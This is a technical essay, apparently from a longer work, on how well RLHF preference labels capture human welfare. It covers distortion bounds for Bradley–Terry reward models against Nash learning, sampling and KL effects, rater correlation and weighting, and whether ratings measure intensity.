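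The classic results usually rule out raters who barely care about anything, for example by requiring each rater's utilities to add up to one. Even then, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options if the rule can use a lottery, and at least as fast as the square of the number of options if it must name one winner. The Borda rule has infinite distortion, because a response that everyone ranks second can win even if it is worth nothing to anyone.

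Random choice changes this, since a rater who barely prefers one response often picks the other. Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same choice sharpness β. Because utilities run from 0 to 1, β determines how often a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0.

Their proofs enclose the logistic curve between two straight lines. For a utility difference d between 0 and 1,

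ℓ·β·d ≤ σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ β·d/4, where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

The upper line touches the curve at d = 0, and the lower line meets it at d = 0 and d = 1. Averaging over all raters gives a limit on how often a response x can beat a response y:

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β · ( W(x)/4 − ℓ·W(y) )

For raters who prefer x, this follows from the upper line, and for raters who prefer y, from the lower line. (In both cases ℓ ≤ 1/4 lets us loosen one of the two terms.) If x wins at least half of the comparisons, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so W(y)/W(x) is at most

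c(β) = 1/(4ℓ) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The number of responses does not appear in this formula.

| β | How often a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | c(β) | 1/c(β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 20% |

Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible value for β, assuming raters pick the worst response over the best 1% of the time. But β depends on the largest stake anyone has, because that stake sets the length of the scale. In the rescaled noodle example, a mild preference is worth 0.2. If raters with that preference pick the peanut sauce 90% of the time, β is about 11 and c(β) is 5.5.

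### What no method can avoid

With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below c(β). The proof uses the population from the previous section, in which a minority strongly prefers one special response and every comparison is a fair coin toss. At β = 5, just under 20% of raters might value the special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The special response then has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others 0.08. A method choosing among 100 responses picks the special one only one time in 100, so the best average utility is about 2.4 times the method's. This ratio approaches c(5) = 2.53 as the number of responses grows and the majority's preference gets weaker.

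Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that this limit holds for any number of raters, even if the developer uses earlier answers to choose the next pair.

The limit depends on having only one label per rater. If each rater labels several pairs and the developer knows which labels belong together, an elaborate method might detect that the same people keep choosing the special response. Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies to any method, including standard RLHF, that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response. If each identified rater labeled every pair very many times, the randomness in their choices would reveal their utility differences, and distortion could fall to 1.

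### Nash learning from human feedback

The inequality also suggests a method that reaches the limit, which is to choose a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Since the best policy doesn't beat the chosen one more than half the time, the best policy's average utility is at most c(β) times that of the chosen policy.

There may be no single response with this property. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by the same margins, even if each of them is consistent. A policy that writes each response a third of the time would still break even against any rival. Voting theorists call such a distribution a maximal lottery. One always exists because it is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each pick a response and the one whose response the raters prefer wins. The game is the same for both players, so an equilibrium strategy has at least an even chance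 against any opponent.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to language models. Halpern and colleagues explain that it uses a model of how often people prefer one response to another, instead of a single score for each response. It trains the policy against versions of itself until the policy approaches the equilibrium.

In the previous section's three-response example, the Bradley–Terry fit gave B the highest reward because B beat C so often. Nash learning would choose A, which wins 60% of comparisons against each rival and has more than twice the average utility. But it makes no difference in the noodle example, because with only two responses, Nash learning and standard training without a KL penalty both choose the one that wins more labels.

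With two responses, the ratio for either method can approach but not exceed c(β). At β = 5, suppose 19% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. B wins 50.5% of comparisons, so both methods choose it, although A's average utility is 2.3 times as high. A loss this large requires strong preferences on one side and weak ones on the other.

With three or more responses, standard training can do worse. Without a KL penalty, it puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most c(β) squared, which is 6.4 at β = 5 and 25 at β = 10. The square arises because a Borda score compares a response with the whole pool. The Borda winner beats a random response from the pool at least half the time, so the pool's average utility is at most c(β) times the winner's. Comparing the best response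 with the winner through the pool adds a second factor of c(β). They also prove that, for large β and at least three responses, the distortion is at least about β, or twice that of Nash learning. The exact distortion is unknown. The same bounds apply to leaderboards such as Arena, which rank models by a Bradley–Terry fit.

### When the policy must stay near a reference model

In practice, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model before RLHF. Only the order of the rewards matters without the penalty, but *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that with it, two reward functions that rank all responses alike can lead to different policies. Gölz and colleagues limit the KL divergence and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. They find that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β.

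Here is a version of their construction with β = 5:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of raters | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Share of the pool that raters compare | 0.05% | 0.05% | 99.9% |
| Win rate against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |
| Probability under the reference model | about 1/2 | about 1/2 | almost 0 |

Raters would prefer A to B 71% of the time, but they are rarely asked to compare the two. Nearly every label for A or B comes from a comparison with C, where B does slightly better because 3% of raters love it, so the reward model scores B above A. The KL limit almost entirely prevents the policy from producing C, so training can only shift probability between A and B. It shifts probability towards B, whose average utility is about a sixth of A's. At β = 10, the same construction with a minority of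 one rater in 5,000 gives a ratio of 500.

Nash learning keeps its guarantee of c(β) because the argument only requires the best permitted policy to be among the opponents. The guarantee also holds if developers use a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, but the comparison is then with policies no further from the reference model than the learned policy.

However, the example needs a very unusual reference model. C's fitted reward is far higher than A's or B's, so training shifts probability toward C. By our calculation, standard training puts nine times as much probability on B as on A, and less than 1% on C, only if the reference model's chance of writing C is around 10^(−31) or lower.

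### How response pairs are sampled

All these bounds for standard training assume that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently from one pool. Gölz and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the distortion of standard training has no upper limit for any value of β.

We can see how this might happen with four responses, if developers compare each response almost only with its neighbours in a chain from A to D. (Something similar could occur if raters compared each new version of a model only with the version before it.) Let β = 10:

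| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 20% of raters | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Utility for another 20% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility for the other 60% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Win rate against the response to its left | – | 76% | 77% | 11% |
| Fitted reward (A set to 0) | 0 | 1.16 | 2.38 | 0.30 |

The Bradley–Terry fit sets each reward gap between neighbours to the log odds, which gives +1.16, +1.22 and −2.08. These add up to +0.30, so D gets a higher reward than A even though nobody gets any utility from D. If the reference model almost always writes A or D, training favours D, and average utility can fall from 0.2 to nearly zero.

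Raters would choose A over D 60% of the time if they saw the two together, and A would receive the higher reward if all pairs appeared equally often. But the reward model has to infer how A compares with D from the adjacent pairs in the chain. When raters compare A with B, one group's large loss from switching to B counts for little more than another group's small gain, so the model scores B well above A. It also scores C well above B. D scores below C, but by less than these two gaps combined, so D receives a higher reward than A.

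Nash learning keeps its guarantee here too, because it uses the win rate between A and D directly. It still needs enough labels on that pair to estimate the win rate, so the developer has to collect more labels overall when the pair is rarer. Real language models have so many possible pairs that a model has to predict most win rates from similar pairs. Gölz and colleagues do not account for errors in those predictions.

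Near-duplicate responses can distort the pool even if developers draw the pairs independently. A language model may word one answer in twenty ways and another in only two, so the first appears more often as an opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia and others that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the Bradley–Terry rewards of others. The proposed remedy gives less weight in the loss to responses with many similar responses around them, which requires developers to choose a measure of similarity. Near-copies can also change maximal lotteries, although exact copies don't.

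### The defence of standard training

Gölz and colleagues left open how standard training performs when the comparison pairs come from the reference model. In the 2026 follow-up *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the earlier paper, conclude that it performs fairly well. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the reference model writes.

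Brodkey and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which limits the effect of extreme scores by capping the fitted rewards before the policy is trained. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. In a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β·B. When responses have the same distribution in the comparison data as under the reference model, distortion is at most a constant times β. Nash learning's distortion also grows in proportion to β, but Brodkey and colleagues note that their result for clipped RLHF does not establish the same exact factor.

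This fits the three-response example, in which the reference model's chance of writing C had to be around 10^(−31), which made B about 71. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

Whether real mismatches are extreme depends partly on what counts as a response. If every exact wording is a separate response, small differences between models add up over a long text. If one model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) 10% less probability than another, the two differ by a log ratio of 53 after 500 tokens. The mismatch may be much smaller if we group responses by the answer they give. Developers who collect comparisons on samples from their own model are close to the favourable case. Those who use an off-the-shelf reward model, as the Rufus-Air team did, have less reason to expect a match.

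### Losses within groups

A policy with a high average utility can still serve some people badly. Brodkey and colleagues (October 2026) therefore ask for the same guarantee within each of several groups, such as age groups or users who have chosen a particular setting. The model is told which groups a user belongs to and can vary its answers by group.

If the groups don't overlap, developers can run Nash learning separately on each. But ten overlapping groups could produce 1,024 membership combinations, most of them with too few labels. The paper's method, groupwise learning from human feedback, keeps one policy per group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each label, it updates the policies for the rater's groups and gives more weight to those that appear to beat the mixture. With enough labels, the distortion in every group is at most c(β),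 even if each rater gives only one label. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of raters takes about 100 times as many labels overall as it would for the whole population.

The guarantee improves if members of a group agree. Suppose users can tell the model about a peanut allergy. Everyone in the allergic group prefers soy and ginger, so the model can learn to serve it to them without data on how much they would suffer from peanuts. In the noodle example, it would serve soy and ginger to the allergic rater and peanut sauce to the other two. Total welfare would be 2 higher than if everyone got soy and ginger, the best single policy that perfect ratings could find. When members of a group disagree, the worst-case shortfall is c(β) − 1 times the utility they lose, on average, by sharing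 one policy instead of each getting their favourite response.

Even if a policy guarantees each of several overlapping groups a certain share of its possible welfare, the whole population can get a smaller share. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of user, who all value one response at 1 and another at 0. One group contains the first two kinds and another contains the last two. A policy that gives the good response only to the second kind achieves half the possible welfare in each group but only a third overall. Including a group that contains everyone solves this problem.

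### Measured losses

Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion on two sets of ratings, which they rescaled and treated as utilities. The first set contains 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas. The researchers simulated one comparison per rater and tested the resulting policies on ratings they had held back. For each policy, they recorded the distortion in the group that fared worst:

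| | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning with one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In these simulations, raters always picked the option they had rated higher, so c(β) is infinite and there is no theoretical guarantee. The groupwise policy still achieved about 93% of the benchmark welfare in its worst group. At β = 4, where c(β) is 2.07, its distortion was 1.09 for the coffees and 1.06 for the answers. In the coffee study, ordinary Nash learning raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, which is why serving each of the four coffees a quarter of the time did better by this measure.

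Losses were far below the worst case, but the set-up made large losses unlikely. A KL limit applied to both the learned policies and the benchmark, and by our calculation it kept each of them from serving any one coffee more than about 73% of the time. The studies also did not test standard RLHF. An unpleasant coffee harms a drinker much less than a peanut sauce harms someone with an allergy, so the coffee ratings include few cases where some people have far more at stake than others, which are the cases that produce large losses in theory.

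## Where independence and identical distribution fail among raters

When three or more strategic voters have independent values, meaning that one voter's value doesn't help to predict another's, reported intensity can raise welfare only if an outsider could tell in advance that the voters differ. Whether a team of raters meets that last condition depends on how the developer assigns people to comparisons. The independence of their values depends on what the raters have in common.

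### Random assignment

Suppose that for each comparison a developer picks three people at random from a large pool, and that none of them knows who the others are. Even if people in the pool differ greatly, each of the three places is equally likely to go to someone with high stakes, so before the draw all three have the same distribution of values, a mixture of everyone in the pool. For any given pair of responses, the three values are also independent. The result for identical voters then applies, and no anonymous, incentive-compatible rule yields higher welfare than the best qualified majority rule. We infer that the result extends to raters, since Azrieli and colleagues discuss only voters.

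The pool example shows how much the draw changes. Replace the fixed panel of two neighbours and one distant member with three random members of a large association, two thirds of whom are neighbours. A supporter now gains 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7 on average, and an opponent loses 67. The threshold is 3 × 67/74 ≈ 2.7, so the plan needs all three votes. We calculated the expected welfare for both panels:

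| | Best rule that counts votes | Best anonymous rule that uses strategic reports | Weighted votes, if the designer knows who lives where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours and one distant member | 2.63 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Three random members | 2.63 | 2.63 | 4.47 |

The rule for the fixed panel relied on having exactly two neighbours. A random panel may contain anywhere from zero to three, and the reports no longer help. Adding up honest ratings would yield 4.47 here, so intensity still matters for welfare, but a developer cannot get strategic raters to reveal it. The last column shows that if the developer looks up who the three people are, they are no longer identical, and weighted yes-or-no votes achieve as much as honest ratings.

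If raters are honest, random assignment makes the share of labels for A approach the share of the pool that would choose A, which is what Halpern and colleagues mean by the population's preference. A reward model trained on these labels can still lose welfare because they omit intensity, but not because they misrepresent how many people prefer each option.

### Quotas, filters and changing standards

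Many projects do not assign raters at random. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two experts and two crowdworkers judge every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that these raters come from a pool of 227 people and that the experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field. An outsider therefore knows that two of the four raters differ from the other two, so intensity ratings could in theory help again. If clinicians judge all the medical questions, the raters for any one question come from the same group, but the best threshold may differ between subjects. Where raters choose their own tasks, the mix of raters on each task depends on who wants to do it.

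Quotas cause a more basic problem for a reward model, because its scores reflect each group's share of the labels rather than its share of the users. Suppose 30% of experts and 60% of crowdworkers prefer A to B. If each group provides half the labels, A wins 45% of comparisons and gets the lower score. But if nine out of ten users resemble the crowdworkers and the rest resemble the experts, 57% of users prefer A.

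*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the expert and crowdworker labels in MultiPref. On the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, so some of the difference between the groups must be chance. We calculated what chance alone would produce if the groups did not differ and every rater gave a pair's most common label 67% of the time and each of the other two (one of them a tie) 16.5% of the time. Two experts would then disagree about half the time, and groups that each agreed internally would name opposite winners 9.6% of the time. Chance would produce fewer reversals if some pairs are much easier than others, so the groups may really differ, but these figures don't establish that they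 do.

Developers can also make a random sample of raters unrepresentative by filtering the labels afterwards. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA collected up to five ratings and kept the three closest to each other, as it later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. It also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Suppose five random people judge each pair, and 20% of the pool holds a minority view. If the views form two clear camps, the three closest ratings always come from whichever camp is larger among the five. The minority supplies those ratings only when at least three of the five hold its view, which happens 5.8% of the time, even before the team removes any raters.

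Raters' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes calling both answers bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, which the study uses to identify a voter, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

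Relative judgements were much steadier. In 2024, when the data are densest, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A developer can therefore pool pairwise labels from different months with less risk than absolute verdicts such as a thumb up or down. Chen and colleagues corrected the absolute verdicts by using other unchanged models judged in the same month to estimate the drift. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

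### Majority rule with correlated values

Raters who read the same two responses react to the same facts. If B contains an obvious error, all three raters will probably prefer A, so their values are correlated for a developer who must choose a voting rule before seeing the pair. Raters who share an employer, a culture or a set of instructions may also tend to prefer the same response.

The sign lemma, under which strong and weak supporters have the same chance of winning, fails when raters are correlated. Strong and weak supporters may then expect different reports from everyone else, so their own best reports may differ.

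The most familiar kind of correlation does not harm majority rule. Schmitz and Tröger assume that voters are alike in advance, that options are alike in advance, and that voters' values are affiliated, which roughly means that the higher one voter's value is, the higher the values that voter should expect others to have. Simple majority is then the best anonymous rule among those under which truthful reporting is best whatever the others report. Affiliation is likely to hold for pairs in which one answer is better for nearly everyone.

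Majority rule can fail when a strong preference is a sign that other people mildly disagree. Schmitz and Tröger give an example with three voters, values of ±1 and ±3, and a hidden event that affects everyone. To adapt this to recipes, suppose A contains peanuts in half of all comparisons and B does in the other half. Nine tenths of raters prefer the peanut recipe by 1, and the rest have a mild allergy and prefer the other recipe by 3. The developer must choose a rule for three raters without knowing which recipe contains peanuts.

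If the raters split two to one, the one who disagrees is allergic 90% of the time. Siding with the other two then gains 2 and loses 3. We calculated what each rule achieves compared with always serving B:

| Rule | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1.044 |
| Follow a unanimous panel, otherwise toss a coin | 1.098 |
| Follow a unanimous panel, otherwise side with the lone dissenter | 1.152 |
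| Use reported intensity (described below) | 1.287 |
| Know every value | 1.287 |

The coin-toss rule is the best of the rules under which honesty is each rater's best choice whatever the others report. Siding with the dissenter does better and is still Bayesian incentive compatible, because the other two raters agree 82% of the time, whichever recipe contains peanuts, and an honest label then wins. Schmitz and Tröger describe siding with the dissenter as choosing an option if an odd number of voters prefer it, and they call the rule fragile. A rater who learned that the other two had split would do better by lying.

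They leave open whether the best rule under correlation has to use intensity. Our version shows that even three identical raters can gain from reporting intensity if their values are correlated. If A contains peanuts, the possible values are 1 and −3, and if B does, they are −1 and 3. The developer adds up the reports but tosses a coin if they include values from both lists. A rater who exaggerates 1 to 3 gives up an 81% chance of winning for a coin toss, and no other lie helps the rater either.

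The reported numbers help here only because a developer can tell from them which recipe contains peanuts. A developer who read the recipes could achieve the same 1.287 by counting votes and choosing the peanut recipe only when all three raters vote for it. Siding with dissenters makes sense only if the three raters are choosing for themselves. It would be wrong for a model that serves the whole pool, because the peanut recipe is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 more to the average person.

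### How many independent raters a group is worth

Correlation also makes labels less informative. Suppose n labels each have variance s² and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(s²/n) · [ 1 + (n − 1)·ρ ]

Independent labels would have a variance of s²/n, so the correlated ones are worth only

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Five raters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent raters. The denominator is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced for samples of people who live or work together. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ for such samples as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Agreement that extends to the whole population does not count towards ρ, since the developer wants to measure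 that agreement.

| Raters in one group | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

As the group grows, the effective number of raters approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.1, nine raters are worth five independent ones, 81 are worth nine, and no number of raters is worth ten. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) inverts the formula to find how many raters a given precision requires. Even a small correlation can hide the effects of intensity. In the earlier example with a 60–40 split, a developer needed about 865 independent labels at β = 1 to see that the minority's stronger preference outweighed the majority's. With ρ = 0.01, one group of any size is worth fewer than 100 independent raters, so the developer would need to recruit from more groups.

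*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the formula to 1,000 raters in five groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones, and the margin of error on a win rate near 50% grows from about 3 percentage points to 14. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

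Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that averaging does not remove a shift in one direction, even if raters are independent. Suppose stressful working conditions make raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a soothing answer, and a fifth of the labels come from people working under such conditions. The win rate moves from 50% to 53% however many labels the developer buys, and the reward gap moves from 0 to 0.12. With the penalty of λ = 0.1 from the noodle example, a policy that had previously written both answers equally often would then write the soothing one 77% of the time. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, not preference labelling.

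Replacing people with repeated calls to an AI judge increases the correlation between ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 among ten ratings of the same item by the same model, so the ten were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### People who label more count for more

The Bradley–Terry loss sums over labels, so someone who supplies ten times as many labels has ten times the weight. Suppose six people judge pairs of noodle recipes, where each pair has one version with peanuts and one without. Five people prefer the peanut version and label one pair each, while the sixth prefers the version without peanuts and labels ten. The peanut version wins 5 of the 15 labels, so its fitted advantage is log(5/10) = −0.69. If each person had equal weight, its advantage would be log(5/1) =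 1.61.

This is in effect a weighted vote, with weights set by how much time people have and how much work the developer gives them. The best weights would instead reflect how much each person has at stake. The sixth person's extra weight may happen to improve welfare if they have an allergy, but if they just work quickly, it lets one mild preference override five others.

The number of labels per rater is sometimes very uneven. At one stage of Anthropic's work for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. We calculate that this is at least as concentrated as a dataset with 31 equal contributors. *GameLabel-10K* (2024) collected image preferences through a mobile game, and 16 players made nearly half of the judgements.

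Other projects spread the work more evenly. On *3D Arena* (2025), a public site for comparing generated 3D models, 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes. The median user cast 8, and fewer than 4% cast more than 50.

A developer can restore equal weight among raters by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels its rater gave. This makes the estimates noisier, because someone who labelled a single pair then counts as much as someone who labelled hundreds. The method also requires a record of who gave each label, and Jha notes that HelpSteer2 was published without that record.

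### Whether disagreement is noise or a stable difference

If two raters disagree because one of them misread an answer, more labels will correct the mistake, and following the majority loses little welfare. If they disagree because they want different things, more labels only measure the split more precisely, and the welfare loss depends on how much each side stands to gain or lose. Asking the same people again is one way to tell these cases apart.

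In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. The responses differed in how they used what an assistant remembers about a user, and participants preferred the same response 68% of the time. A person who picks the response they like better 80% of the time would repeat their choice at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The rate was 73.9% when participants had first called their preferred response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This fits the assumption that people choose more consistently when they care more, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

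Two equally reliable people with the same preferences would also agree 68% of the time. If raters were evenly divided in what they wanted, two random raters would agree only half the time. Agreement between people therefore has to be compared with agreement between one person's repeated answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. Both figures are close to 68%, so noise might account for most of the disagreement, but the tasks and raters were too different to be sure.

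People were more consistent when they rated how similar two responses were, a task that doesn't ask for a preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Agreement between people on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that people have stable personal standards, although one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the field still has no tools to tell whether a particular label reflects a stable preference, a weak one or none at all.

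In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons behind disagreements. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and judged that individual tastes or unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses did in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. This is good evidence that most disagreements are reasonable, but not that they are stable, because someone who prefers the short answer today might choose the long one tomorrow.

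Raters' differences in values may be easier to see if the responses they compare also differ in values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed responses written to express contrasting values, such as religious and secular advice, to representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries. Preferences varied widely within each country, though some of that spread is probably noise, since each person saw only about seven prompts for each of the two main contrasts. Answers from 21 language models to the same prompts in English varied far less and matched the values of only 41% of people. If raters compare only such answers, the dataset may contain few of the choices on which they differ most.

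Standard reward models also tend not to reflect disagreements recorded in the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that these models predicted similar reward gaps whether raters agreed or disagreed about a pair, even after training on every individual label. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards were better at identifying the divisive pairs.

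## Whether ratings measure intensity well enough to help

Pairwise labels leave out intensity, so a developer might ask raters for it. The earlier calculations for honest raters assumed that a rating equals the rater's true utility difference, but an honest rating can differ from it in two ways. There may be random error, as when a rater gives the same pair of responses a 6 today and an 8 tomorrow. Raters may also use the scale differently, with some always giving larger numbers than other people who feel the same.

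### Random error and scale use

Suppose three honest, independent raters compare responses A and B. Each rater's value for A minus their value for B is −10, −1, 1 or 10, with equal probability. With B's welfare set to zero, serving A whenever the true differences sum to more than zero yields an expected welfare of 4.875. Majority rule yields 4.125, so accurate ratings increase expected welfare by 0.75 compared with labels. The table shows what happens when raters get the direction right but sometimes write 1 for 10 or 10 for 1.

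| What the developer adds up | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| True values | 4.875 |
| Ratings with the right size 90% of the time | 4.62 |
| Votes (majority rule) | 4.125 |
| Ratings with the right size 70% of the time | 4.12 |
| Ratings with a random size | 3.61 |
| Ratings of ±10 from one rater and ±1 from the other two | 2.75 |

Ratings beat votes only if raters get the size right at least 70% of the time. Below that, the developer would do better to ignore the sizes. Differences in how raters use the scale do the most damage. In the last row, one rater always writes 10 or −10 and the others always write 1 or −1, so the first rater wins every disagreement.

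Asking the same people again reduces random error, but it doesn't change their habits in using the rating scale. Recruiting more people reduces the error from those habits too, provided the habits are unrelated to which response people prefer. If half of a large, closely divided group writes numbers ten times as large as the other half for the same feelings, the average rating still favors the better response, but 100 such raters are only as informative as 60 who share a scale. But if people with peanut allergies avoided extreme numbers, their losses would look too small no matter how many of them the developer recruited.

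### What normalising removes

The usual correction for scale use is to divide each rater's ratings by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. This works well in the example above, where the rater who writes ±10 and the two who write ±1 all end up at ±1, which restores majority rule and its 4.125. If the first rater had instead multiplied every true value by ten, dividing would restore the full 4.875, because the three raters' true values have the same spread.

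The correction fails when people's stakes differ. In the pool example, a neighbour's values (10 or −100) have an average of −45 and a standard deviation of 55. Normalising changes the numbers as follows:

| | Neighbour for / against | Distant member for / against | When the plan passes | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 / −100 | 1 / −1 | Both neighbours are for | 5 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 0.18 / −1.82 | 1 / −1 | All three are for | 2.625 |
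| Centred, then divided | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | Any two are for | −17.25 |

Dividing brings the association back to unanimity, the best rule that only counts votes, so asking for numbers has gained nothing. Centring, which subtracts each rater's average first, turns the ratings into plain votes under simple majority, and the plan now passes in cases where one neighbour loses 100. It does this by moving the zero point. A neighbour's 10 becomes 55 before the division, as if a mild supporter were an enthusiastic one. (Centring is harmless when raters score each response separately, because the constant cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other.)

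A developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether someone whose numbers spread widely has a lot at stake or just likes large numbers. Normalised ratings still show which comparisons matter more to a given rater and which matter less. Giving each rater a limited number of strong marks would reveal roughly the same information.

A rater's spread is also hard to estimate from a few ratings. With 25 ratings that follow a bell curve, the estimate is typically off by about 14%, and the error is larger if the rater rarely feels strongly. A rater with a peanut allergy who sees no peanut recipes will look like everyone else. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote the machine-learning researcher John Langford on paper reviews for a 2012 conference: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful."

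### Scores against comparisons

Comparing two things seems easier than putting a number on each, and there is some evidence that it is. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers. Half the workers, chosen at random, gave numbers and the other half said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors:

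| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Extra time for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 85% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 126% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 71% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 66% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 103% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 36% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 76% |

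Scoring was slower in every task and less accurate in six of the seven. The last two tasks are the closest to judging model responses. They have no right answer, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with each other, and it was nearly equal for the two formats. An earlier version of the work, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), gave some quite different figures, including a 46% error for scored distances, but the direction of the results was mostly the same.

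The paper also compares the estimates a developer gets by combining many answers in each format. If errors follow a bell curve, both formats improve at the same rate as answers accumulate, so the better format depends on how noisy a single answer is, not on the number of answers. With five workers per format, comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks tested, although scores were slightly better for estimating the number of spelling mistakes.

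These results are limited evidence about intensity because each circle has one true area, which everybody is trying to estimate. Random mistakes in the comparisons also provide information about size, since workers confuse similar circles more often than different ones. The allergic rater and the two peanut lovers are not estimating a shared quantity, and even a perfectly reliable comparison from each of them would omit how strongly they feel, which the developer needs to know.

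Wang and Shah start from the opposite worry, that scores might be worthless beyond the order they imply. They assume each reviewer may distort the true values in any way that preserves their order. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer gets one paper at random. The paper with the higher score is then always the lenient reviewer's, so picking it is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule for turning the two scores into a choice is guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

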